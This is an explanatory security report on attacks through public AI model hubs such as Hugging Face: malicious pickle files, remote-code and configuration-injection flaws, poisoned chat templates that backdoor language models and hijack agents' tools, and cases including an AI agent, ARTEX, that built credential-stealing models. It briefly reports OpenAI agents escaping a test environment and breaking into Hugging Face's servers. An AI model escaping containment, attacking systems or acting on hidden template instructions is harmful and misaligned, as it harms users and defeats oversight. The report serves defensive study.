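# Security risks of public AI model repositories: malicious models, stolen accounts and supply-chain attacks

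## What does a user trust when loading a model from a public repository?

A model repository, or hub, is a public site where people publish and download AI models, datasets and related tools. Anyone can open an account, and users can usually download and start a stranger's model with one line of code. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which says it now hosts more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million apps. The other main hubs are ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba; Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions; Ollama, for people who run language models on their own computers; and Civitai, where people mostly share image generators.

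In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the platform and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. The sale would give the hub to its largest contributor of open models and data. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

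Security researchers worry about hubs mainly because of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a supplier's product or its delivery, and the target then willingly installs it. For a company that builds a product on a downloaded model, the model's publisher and the hub are both suppliers, even if the company has never thought of them that way.

### What a repository holds

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder of files managed with Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of source code. Git records each set of changes as a commit and labels it with a commit hash, a 40-character string computed from the files and their history. If anyone alters a file, the new commit gets a different hash, so a hash identifies one exact state of the repository. A branch name such as "main", by contrast, is a movable label that normally points to the newest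 commit.

Most of a repository consists of the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A configuration file gives the type of model, the number of layers, the vocabulary size and whatever else a program needs to rebuild the model's structure. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows that saving a model with the company's software produces just these two files, `model.safetensors` and `config.json`. Published language models usually also come with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and a chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. Some repositories also contain Python code, typically because the model has a new design that the standard libraries do not yet support.

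A visitor to the model's page first sees the model card, a text file in which the publisher describes the model, its intended uses and its limits. The card starts with a block of labels for the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the earlier model from which the publisher made this one). According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site uses these labels to fill in the page, link to the base model and sort search results. But the publisher supplies the labels, and a page that names a false base model can look much like an accurate one.

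Datasets are stored in the same kind of repository, and a user can also load one with a single line of code. The hosted apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, let visitors try a model in the browser. Developers can build them with Gradio (Hugging Face's toolkit for simple interfaces), package them as Docker containers or publish them as plain web pages. A Gradio or Docker Space normally runs its developer's code on Hugging Face's servers, so the platform is running code written by strangers.

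Every repository belongs to a person's or an organisation's account. Members of an organisation can contribute to its repositories, within roles that its administrators set. Programs act for an account holder by presenting an access token, a secret string that works like a password. Some tokens give access to everything the holder can access, but a fine-grained token can be limited to a particular model, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains. A user who trusts a well-known organisation is therefore trusting everyone who can write to its repositories, and every machine on which they keep a token with write access.

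### One load, step by step

To run Llama 2, a language model from Meta, a developer can use Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models. The developer only has to call the library's `from_pretrained` function with the name `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf`, as in the example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

In the model's name, the part before the slash is the namespace, which is the account's name, and the part after it is the repository. The call gives no version, so the library fetches the current commit on "main", the default according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. The developer is trusting that the name is right and that the same people still control it. Many load calls come from tutorials or from code that someone else wrote months before, and nothing in the line shows whether the account has since changed hands or someone has replaced the files. Developers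 can protect against later replacement by pinning the revision, which means passing a commit hash so that the library always fetches that version of the repository. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen commit was already bad.

When a developer loads a model, the library downloads the files from Hugging Face or, for large files, from a worldwide network of servers that keep copies. It then stores them on the developer's disk for reuse. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* describes how both the servers and the local store name files by a hash of their content, which prevents an old copy from being mistaken for a new one. The developer still depends on the platform to deliver the files that the publisher uploaded. A matching hash shows only that the files are the publisher's, and the publisher may be malicious. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still advises caution with models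 that include their own code. If the platform removes a harmful repository, the copies already on users' disks remain.

**The configuration file determines which classes are used.** A class is a template from which a program builds an object. Transformers contains classes for many model designs and picks one by reading the `model_type` entry in the configuration file. If the entry is missing, the library guesses from the model's name. The code therefore normally comes from Transformers, and the repository supplies settings. The developer trusts the library's code to treat them only as settings, even if a hostile publisher wrote them.

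To load a model with a custom architecture, the library has to run Python files from the repository. Transformers is meant to refuse this remote code unless the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face tells users to do so only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read, since the code will run on their own machine. It also recommends pinning the revision, because the code on "main" may change after the developer has read it. Many users may skip the review, since switching on the setting is much easier than reading the files.

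**The library reads the weights.** Transformers builds a model of the right shape and fills it with the numbers from the download. Large models are split across several files, with an index that records which file holds which part; one example in the documentation has 29 gigabytes of weights in six files. Saving an object in memory to a file is called serialisation, and rebuilding it from the file is called deserialisation. If the repository offers weights as safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout, Transformers loads those. Older repositories may have only pickle files, which use Python's built-in format and can call functions while a program is reading them. The publisher decides which formats to upload, so a developer who accepts the defaults leaves part of this choice to the publisher.

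**The model runs.** The developer now trusts the model's behaviour, though the previous steps give very little reason to. A model with the right name, an intact download and a safe file format may still have a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone trained or built into it and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It may also be worse, or more biased, than its card claims. How much this matters depends on what the developer connects to the model. A wrong answer in a chat window may mislead one reader, but if the model writes code for a company, or works as an agent that can send email and run commands, its output leads to actions, perhaps without anyone checking it first.

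### Who can be harmed, and what attackers want

The person who downloads a model is the most obvious victim. Attackers put malicious code where loading the model will run it, normally with the same permissions as the person who loaded it. The computers of people who work with models tend to hold passwords, keys to cloud services and access tokens. They often also have powerful graphics processors, which an attacker can use to mine cryptocurrency or rent out. An attacker targeting a particular company may find the developer's machine more useful as a foothold from which to quietly explore the company's network.

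Some attackers prefer to change what the model does. This works if the victim uses the model and trusts its output, even if the attacker runs no program on the victim's machine. The people harmed may never have heard of the repository, such as customers of a firm that built its product on the altered model.

Publishers are targets because other people trust them. An attacker who obtains a publisher's token with write permission can replace files that thousands of programs already load, without having to persuade anyone to try an unknown account. An attacker can get such a token by attacking someone who downloads models. Hugging Face's download tool can read a saved token from a folder on the user's disk, and a malicious payload running with that user's permissions can generally read the same folder. If the user also publishes models and the token has write permission, the attacker can upload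 an altered version, and everyone who loads "main" from that account will receive it. A fine-grained token that can only read one model would prevent this upload.

The platform is the third possible victim. Hugging Face scans uploaded files, displays datasets in the browser and runs Spaces. Each of these services processes material from strangers on the company's own systems, and a flaw in one of them could expose other customers or the platform's own secrets. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's servers. An attacker with enough control of the platform could in principle alter files across all repositories, not just those of a publisher whose account was stolen.

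### How hubs compare with software package registries

Most of these problems have already occurred in package registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Like model hubs, these registries let almost anyone publish, and anyone can install a package with a short command. Attackers have registered misleading names, stolen publishers' tokens and hidden payloads in code that runs during installation. Many of the lessons from registries also apply to hubs, including the value of scanning uploads, protecting accounts and pinning versions.

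Some habits from PyPI and npm carry over less well to model repositories. On PyPI and npm, a publisher has to release any change under a new version number, so a program that requests version 2.1 keeps getting the same files. Hugging Face's equivalent is the commit hash, but the usual load call specifies only the repository, and a 40-character hash is harder to remember and compare than a version number. Dependencies also differ. When a package lists another package it needs, the installer fetches it, so a false entry tends to cause problems. The base model on a model card is often only a statement about the model's origin, and a complete set of weights will load even if that statement is false.

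The largest difference from software packages is in the files themselves. Hugging Face's *Repositories* describes storage built for binary files of up to a terabyte. Files that large are slow to copy and inspect, but even a small model would be nearly as hard to review. Someone who doubts a software package can read its source code or compare two versions line by line. Attackers try to make malicious code hard to follow, and reviewers miss things, but the instructions are there to find. A model's weights are millions or billions of numbers that contain no such instructions. Further training may slightly change a large share of them, and a reviewer cannot tell from a list of the changes what the model will now do. Retraining the model to compare the results is rarely practical, because it costs too much and many publishers do not release their data. Reviewers mostly have to test the model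 by running it, and a backdoor with an unusual trigger can get through any test that does not include the trigger.

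## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

A file of model weights should contain only numbers, but a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Some of these instructions fetch and call functions that the file's creator chose, so opening a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle calls functions because some objects cannot be restored without them. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle cannot save an open file, so the object's author adds code that reopens the file on loading and moves forward to the line the object had reached.

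Programmers can control this process by giving a class a method called `__reduce__`, which usually returns a function and its arguments. When an object is saved, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file. When the file is loaded, Python calls the function with those arguments and treats the result as the rebuilt object. The file doesn't contain the function's code, so the function must already exist on the computer that loads the file. This hardly restricts an attacker, because every Python installation includes functions that run system commands.

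Researchers call the part of Python that follows these instructions the pickle machine. It takes the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile on which it adds and removes items at the top. Suppose a programmer writes a harmless class whose `__reduce__` method returns the function `print` and the text "hello". In pickle's oldest and most readable version, and leaving out some bookkeeping, the saved object consists of six instructions:

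| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Finds the function `print` by its name | `print` |
| MARK | Marks where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| STRING `hello` | Adds the text | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the bundle and keeps the result | `None` |
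| STOP | Hands the top item to the program | empty |

Python prints "hello" when it reaches REDUCE, while the file is still loading. The program then receives `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because `print` returns it. Python does not check that the call returned the kind of object that was originally saved, and a program that checks the result afterwards is too late because the call has already run. An attacker can put such a call at the beginning of a model file, so that Python runs it before assembling any of the model's layers, even if the rest of the file is damaged or contains no weights.

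An attacker only has to replace `print` with a function that runs system commands, and "hello" with a command. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the file can also fetch `exec` or `eval`, which run Python code supplied as text. The attacker can then put a whole program in the argument.

Harmless files use the same instructions. In slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, Zhou (2024) disassembled a pickle containing a small vocabulary table. GLOBAL fetches `OrderedDict`, a kind of table from Python's standard library, and REDUCE calls it to make an empty one. The next instructions fill the table with words and their numbers. A reviewer therefore can't reject a file just for calling a function, and has to check which function it calls and with what arguments.

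Code can also run without REDUCE. Python executes a module (a file of Python code) when first importing it, so GLOBAL alone can be dangerous, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) pointed out. Other instructions change existing objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how these instructions can change objects outside the model, letting a malicious file tamper with the program loading it.

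### Why machine learning adopted pickle

Most people who build models work in Python, which includes pickle. After training, a researcher may want to save the weights along with the settings, the vocabulary and the state of the training run. Pickle can save nearly all of this with one command, so the researcher doesn't have to design a file format.

According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch, a widely used framework (a library for building, training and running models), made pickle its official format in 2018, which effectively set the industry standard. PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the "state dict", a table of a model's parameters and their values, but `torch.save` writes this table with pickle too (PyTorch, *Serialization semantics*, 2026). So a publisher who wants to share only weights may still produce a file that Python opens by following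 instructions inside it.

Python's developers had known about the danger long before. In a discussion on Python's bug tracker, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), Jeremy Hylton wrote that pickle did not seem to have been designed to load untrusted files safely. In *new features for 2.3?*, Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), called attempts to load pickles from untrusted sources "insane" and wanted to remove the existing protections. At the time, Python refused to call functions during loading unless someone had marked them as safe. The developers dropped this check because, they wrote in a Python design document, it gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had done the audit needed to show that the check worked, and bugs made it easy to get around.

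Users were left with a warning to load only pickles they trust. This was probably workable while most people loaded files they or their colleagues had saved. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011), presented at the Black Hat conference, detailed how pickle could create objects of any class Python could find. Machine learning developers adopted the format anyway, and model hubs then made it normal to load files from strangers. Liu and colleagues argue that developers knew the risk and accepted it for convenience. By the time safer formats arrived, replacing pickle meant converting old models and changing the many programs that read them.

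The move away from pickle is incomplete. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 used pickle. The second figure excludes older repositories, so it doesn't measure the change across the whole site, but it suggests that recent publishers depend on pickle much less. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM are among those that still use it.

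Loading only colleagues' files still leaves some risk. When PyTorch decided to restrict `torch.load` by default, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited an attack inside ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in *BC-Breaking Change*. An intern there had sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

### Pickle inside other files

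Files that don't end in `.pkl` can still contain pickle. PyTorch files usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, and since version 1.6 they have normally been zip archives. Each archive contains a folder of weights, stored as plain blocks of numbers, and a pickle file called `data.pkl` with the instructions for assembling them. PyTorch loads each block only when the instructions refer to it, so a malicious call at the start of `data.pkl` runs before any weights are loaded.

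To find out how widespread this was, Liu and colleagues traced the code of machine-learning libraries from their public loading functions down to pickle. They then read the code by hand and built test files to confirm that each route worked. They found 22 routes across five frameworks:

| Framework | Main use | File types | Where the pickle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Arrays of numbers | `.npy`, `.npz` | Directly in a `.npy` file, or in a `.npy` file inside a `.npz` archive |
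| Joblib | Saving Python objects, often models from the scikit-learn library | `.joblib` | Directly in the file, or under one of six kinds of compression |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.mar`, `.tgz` | Directly in the file, in a zip or tar archive, or in an archive within another |
| TensorFlow/Keras | Neural networks | `.keras` | In an archive, including inside NumPy files that hold the weights |
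| NeMo | Nvidia's toolkit for speech and language models | `.nemo` | In a PyTorch or Joblib file inside a tar archive |

Not every file of these types is dangerous to open. NumPy, for example, stores ordinary arrays of numbers without pickle. It runs pickle instructions only if the array contains general Python objects and the caller has set `allow_pickle=True`, according to Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026).

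Archives keep a model's weights and settings together in one file, and compression makes the download smaller, but both can hide a pickle from anyone who looks only at the outer file. Searching a compressed file for the name of a dangerous function will usually find nothing, because compression has rewritten the bytes. A `.nemo` archive can contain a Joblib file that contains a compressed pickle, and a single loading call unpacks every layer and then follows the pickle's instructions. A scanner has to unpack the same layers in the same way, and most of the 22 routes defeated the scanners that Liu and colleagues tested.

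A file's extension doesn't reliably show its format. A `.bin` file may be a plain pickle or one of several kinds of archive. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. They found that 685 used pickle and 580 did not, and they could not access the remaining one.

Malicious models already come in several file formats. Ali and Case ran models from public hubs, recorded each one's requests to the operating system, and detected 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. Only 19 were plain pickle files, and the rest were mostly PyTorch, Joblib and NumPy files. The researchers classed two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the range of formats may partly reflect people testing what was possible.

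One of those two, uploaded in March 2026, posed as a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Its weights file was in a tar format that PyTorch had abandoned years earlier but could still read. Ali and Case recorded each step of the load. The usual `from_pretrained` call opened the file and unpacked the archive into a temporary folder, where Python found a short pickle. When Python reached the pickle's REDUCE instruction, it started a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and the shell connected to the attacker's server. In this arrangement, called a reverse shell, the victim's computer makes the connection and the attacker then types commands into it remotely. The file was about 10 kilobytes, whereas the model it imitated would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, according to the public warning *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).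 The fake model had 108 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though a download does not prove that anyone loaded the file.

Maintainers have responded differently to reports of these routes. The Keras team closed the route through NumPy weights in version 3.9.0. Liu and colleagues also reported that TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, opens PyTorch files inside its own archives. TorchServe's developers replied that this was intentional. Nvidia fixed NeMo's route through Joblib but postponed work on the route through PyTorch for a year. Nvidia accepted that the problem was real but said it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". PyTorch now refuses most function calls by default, but NeMo switches that restriction off to keep its models working. Users with an up-to-date PyTorch may still be exposed by another library that calls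 it.

### From a model file to remote control

*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, traces an attack from the model files to the attacker's control server. A suspicious account had uploaded four `.pth` files to Hugging Face. Two, `kcp.pth` and `ws.pth`, were only 495 bytes each, far too small to contain a useful model. If someone opened either file with `torch.load`, the pickle ran a system command that quietly fetched a script from the attacker's server. The command passed the script straight to the shell without saving it to disk, so a security tool that checks only saved files would miss it.

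A third file, `wsc.pth`, already contained nearly the same script. The script checked the computer's processor type, downloaded a Linux program of about 2.9 megabytes, gave it permission to run and started it. This version downloaded the program from the same Hugging Face account as the model files. The scripts for the other two files downloaded it from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what victims received without changing the repository.

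Once running, the program contacted a server through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service from the internet company Cloudflare that gives a server a public address while hiding its real location. Rapid7 found the control page for VShell on that server. VShell was originally made for security teams that imitate attackers, and its operator can run commands on an infected computer, copy files to and from it, and work in memory without leaving files on the disk. Loading a file of less than 500 bytes could give the attacker continuing control of the machine.

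Rapid7 reported no victims and did not identify the attacker. A group with suspected links to the Chinese state has used VShell, but so many copies circulate that its use is weak evidence of who was responsible. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files on its website, but a developer running a script from a tutorial might never have visited the repository's page.

### What limits the damage

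The payload normally has only the permissions of the person who loads the model. On an ordinary account, it usually can't read other users' private files or alter the operating system unless it also exploits another flaw. It can do much more if someone loads the model as an administrator. Ali and Case found a fake Llama model that searched for passwords in the Linux administrator's command history, which ordinary accounts normally can't read. Its creator evidently expected some people to load models as administrators.

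Isolation reduces what the payload can reach. A user can load an unfamiliar model in a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a program from the rest of the computer but shares the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own operating system and usually gives stronger separation. Neither helps much if the user gives the container or virtual machine access to a home folder that contains credentials. The isolation also has to continue after loading. In 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case detected, the harmful action happened only when they used the loaded model, for example because the pickle had returned an object that ran the payload when called. Loading such a model in a container gives no protection to someone who sees nothing happen and then moves it to a normal machine.

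Blocking all outgoing connections would have stopped the reverse shell and prevented the Rapid7 files from downloading anything. Looser network rules are less dependable. The fake Qwen2 model used an unusual port (a numbered channel for network traffic), which many company firewalls would block. But *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another model that connected to outside servers through port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses, after running commands to identify the computer and its user and collecting settings that often include passwords. Allowing connections only to approved sites would work better, but it might still have let through the program that Rapid7 found on Hugging Face, since a company that uses public models would probably approve that site. It is safer to download the files first and then load them with the network switched off, although a payload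 could still delete or encrypt any files it could reach.

Deleting a malicious file is not enough if it has already run with network access, because the attacker may have copied credentials or installed other programs. According to the warning about the fake Qwen2 model, anyone who loaded it should treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every credential accessible from that computer.

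## Can a repository run code without a pickle file?

A repository with no pickle files can still run code on a user's computer. It may contain Python files that a library runs once the user agrees, and flaws in the libraries have sometimes let such code run without the user's agreement. Less directly, an attacker who controls a chat template can change what a language model reads, so that the model prints a harmful command or an agent runs one.

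### Remote code

If Transformers lacks the code for a model's design, the publisher adds Python files to the repository and an `auto_map` entry to `config.json`. This entry maps the library's general loading classes to classes in those files. For example, it might map `AutoModelForCausalLM`, which loads models that generate text, to the class `NewModel` in `modeling_new.py`.

When a developer calls `from_pretrained`, the library reads the configuration first and finds the entry. If the developer has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the Python file and imports it. The import executes the file, so a payload at the top runs before the library opens the weights, whether they are stored in pickle or safetensors format.

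The setting is a plain yes or no. It doesn't restrict the code to building a model or keep it off the network.

People mostly turn this setting on because the model won't load without it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, has the same setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the error that appears when it is off. The message names the Python file, links to it and gives the argument that will allow it to run. Someone in a hurry can copy the argument without following the link. Once the setting is in a script, it stays on for every later run.

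### The ARTEX case

On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published two models on Hugging Face that used remote code to steal credentials. The security company JFrog analysed them, and *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes its findings in detail. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a program that uses a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to carry out attacks. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported on research by another security company, Check Point, into criminals' use of ARTEX.

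The first model was named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` but contained no real weights. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files. The agent had also put the payload in two pickle files and added a chat template that tried to run code, presumably so that the attack could still work if a victim blocked one route. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle and template routes by default. The Python files would still have run for anyone who set `trust_remote_code=True`.

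The payload collected information about the computer and its graphics processors. It also read environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start, often including passwords) and searched for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It then used a write token stored in the payload to upload everything as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker therefore didn't need a separate server, and a company firewall that allowed traffic to Hugging Face would probably have let the stolen data out. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies let their model servers download from Hugging Face but block them from uploading.

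The payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, in what JFrog judged to be a test. The payload uploaded the agent's OpenAI key, its database password and its list of tasks. The leak also showed that the agent was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that sent traffic through home internet connections. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

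The agent next published nine malformed repositories to see how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, the same account, by then renamed, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights files, so scanners had no pickle to find, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The model's payload searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent back data from a real victim.

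### Flaws that bypassed the user's consent

Both ARTEX models relied mainly on `trust_remote_code=True`. Users who leave this setting off expect the library to refuse a repository's code, but in 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in Transformers and Diffusers that let that code run anyway.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the Transformers flaw, listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Transformers copied almost every entry in a model's `config.json` into an internal object without checking whether a publisher should be able to set it. A publisher could therefore set `_attn_implementation_internal`, an internal setting that determined which code Transformers used for attention, the calculation that relates the words in a text to one another.

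Transformers had also gained a feature for downloading faster versions of such code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the setting looked like a repository address, two names separated by a slash, the library downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it. An attacker could put the payload in one repository and point to it with a single line in another's configuration. Someone who inspected the second repository would have found no suspicious Python files.

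Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the danger. Their library already overwrote the public version of the setting when reading a configuration and removed the internal version when saving one, but it did not remove the internal version when reading a stranger's file.

Pluto Security traced the flaw to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and found it in every later version up to 5.2.x. Attackers could exploit it only on computers that also had the optional `kernels` package. The official record, reproduced in *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, because Pluto identified the change that introduced the flaw, but upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes it in either case.

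Hugging Face released that version on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto's report. Transformers now ignores the internal setting and a similar one when they appear in a configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's kernel collection. Pluto would have preferred an allowlist of the settings a configuration file may contain, because a denylist blocks only the settings that developers have thought of.

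The number of people at risk is hard to estimate. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package. The smaller number is the better guide because an attack needed both a vulnerable version and `kernels`, but many downloads come from automated systems, and a company can copy one installation to many machines. Pluto demonstrated the attack but described no real case. It proposed a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, which Hugging Face lowered to 7.8.

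Many users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel fixes, without saying that it let strangers run code. The catalogue entry appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. Around that time, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

The Diffusers flaws came from checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. An image generator has several parts, and a piece of code called a pipeline coordinates them. Some repositories supply their own pipeline, which should run only with the user's consent. When a developer called `from_pretrained`, Diffusers looked for custom code while downloading the repository. It then read the downloaded files again to decide what to load, and did not repeat the check. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found two ways to exploit this gap, and a GitHub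 user called Vancir reported three related ones that share a catalogue number:

| Vulnerability | How code got past the check |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | If the user named no custom pipeline, the loader turned the empty setting into the text "None" and ran a file called `None.py` if the repository had one. The check did not look for that file. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers fetched the configuration, checked it, and then fetched the whole repository separately. A publisher could add custom code between the two requests. |
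| CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked in the wrong place if the pipeline came from a second repository, and did not run at all if the model was already in a local folder. |

All of the bugs affected Diffusers versions before 0.38.0. That version fixed them by moving the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026) dates it to 1 May in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Either way, users had almost three months to upgrade before Zafran published its full explanation on 27 July.

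The `None.py` flaw was the easiest to exploit. The attacker only had to add one file, without changing the configuration. The file could also return a working image generator, so the victim would get the expected pictures and see nothing wrong.

Changing the repository between the two requests was much harder, because the gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. An attacker could not target a specific person this way. But someone who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly add and remove malicious code, and the attack would eventually succeed against some of the people downloading from it. The attack worked only if the files were not already on the user's disk. Pinning a commit hash would have prevented it, since both requests would then return the same version.

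CVE-2026-44513 is a problem for organisations that download models once and then share them internally. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the `trust_remote_code` check was part of the download function, so any load that skipped the download also skipped the check. Custom code in a saved folder would run even with `trust_remote_code` off.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects users who have already agreed to run remote code. The library records which commit it read the configuration from, but sometimes doesn't use that record when it fetches the Python files. A publisher could replace harmless code with malicious code between the two steps. Transformers warns that it has downloaded a new version of the file, but runs it anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the problem, which users can avoid by pinning the revision.

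### Malicious configuration files

The Transformers flaw shows how a single setting can lead a library to an attacker's code. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for configuration files with dangerous settings, which can make a program open a local file, contact a website or load something from another repository. One of their examples is `retrieval_rag.py`, a part of Transformers that could open pickle files at the time. A malicious configuration could direct this official code to a harmful pickle, so the attacker would not need to publish any Python.

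Ding and colleagues gathered the names of 150,000 repositories and searched their configuration files for words such as "file" and "url", web addresses, and paths to folders on the user's disk. They also flagged a file if its `_name_or_path` entry differed from the name of the repository. These simple rules produced 13,091 suspicious repositories in the file category, 1,324 in the website category and 35,761 in the category for other repositories.

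Nearly all of the flagged repositories were probably harmless. The researchers checked 1,000 of them with ConfigScan, a tool they had built around a language model. ConfigScan checks the configuration together with the instructions on the model's page and the library code that will use it. It classified two repositories as risky and 998 as safe, and the researchers reached the same conclusions when they read the files themselves. The rule about names was especially likely to give false alarms, because `_name_or_path` often just records the model the publisher started from.

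Both risky repositories were called RagRetriever, and their configurations referred to unknown repositories. One belonged to an account named HuggingWorm, which suggests a researcher's demonstration rather than a criminal attack. The study gives good reason to think that configuration files can be dangerous, but its "thousands of suspicious repositories" mostly reflect how crude the rules were. A rule that checks only the configuration file can't establish whether a setting is harmful, because that depends on what the library does with it.

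### What a chat template can do

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that puts the weights, the settings and usually a chat template in a single file. Programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can open it directly. Most GGUF models are quantised, which means their weights are stored with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantised models, about 88% of them in GGUF, according to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*. Third parties convert many of these models, so the uploader is often not the developer who trained the model.

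A chat program stores a conversation as separate messages, but a language model reads one continuous text. Before each reply, the program uses the template to join the messages and mark which parts came from the user, the model or the system (standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see). Templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so a template can add a sentence to every conversation, or only to those in which the user types a certain phrase. Templates can add text for legitimate reasons, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that GGUF templates may include system prompts, instructions for using tools and fixed openings for replies.

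A malicious Jinja template can also run code directly. Jinja normally works inside Python, and the template may be able to reach Python's own functions unless the program runs it in a sandbox, a restricted mode that blocks this access. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* lists templates that run without a sandbox as a security risk of the format. In 2024 researchers found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The package ran the GGUF file's template without a sandbox, so a malicious model could execute system commands. Its developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72 by switching to Jinja's sandbox.

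This kind of attack is now harder to carry out on users' computers, because Transformers also uses a sandbox and programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, process templates without Python. But the template in the first ARTEX model would still have threatened servers that use plain Jinja. Elastic, another security company, also lists template injection among the methods used in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

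A sandbox does not stop a template that only adds text. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025) described an attack in which someone puts hidden instructions in the template of a legitimate GGUF model and uploads the result. The weights are unchanged, so testing them finds nothing, and the added text never appears in the chat window. Pillar also warned that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

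Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) then tested such templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. The models answered normally unless a trigger phrase activated the template. Some templates took over an agent's use of its tools.

Anyone who opens a malicious template can read the condition and the text it adds, which is not possible with altered weights. Pillar argues that the difficulty is a practical one, because people do not yet treat templates as code that needs a security review.

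### The Malspark findings

Until November 2026, public evidence of poisoned templates came mainly from laboratory tests. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

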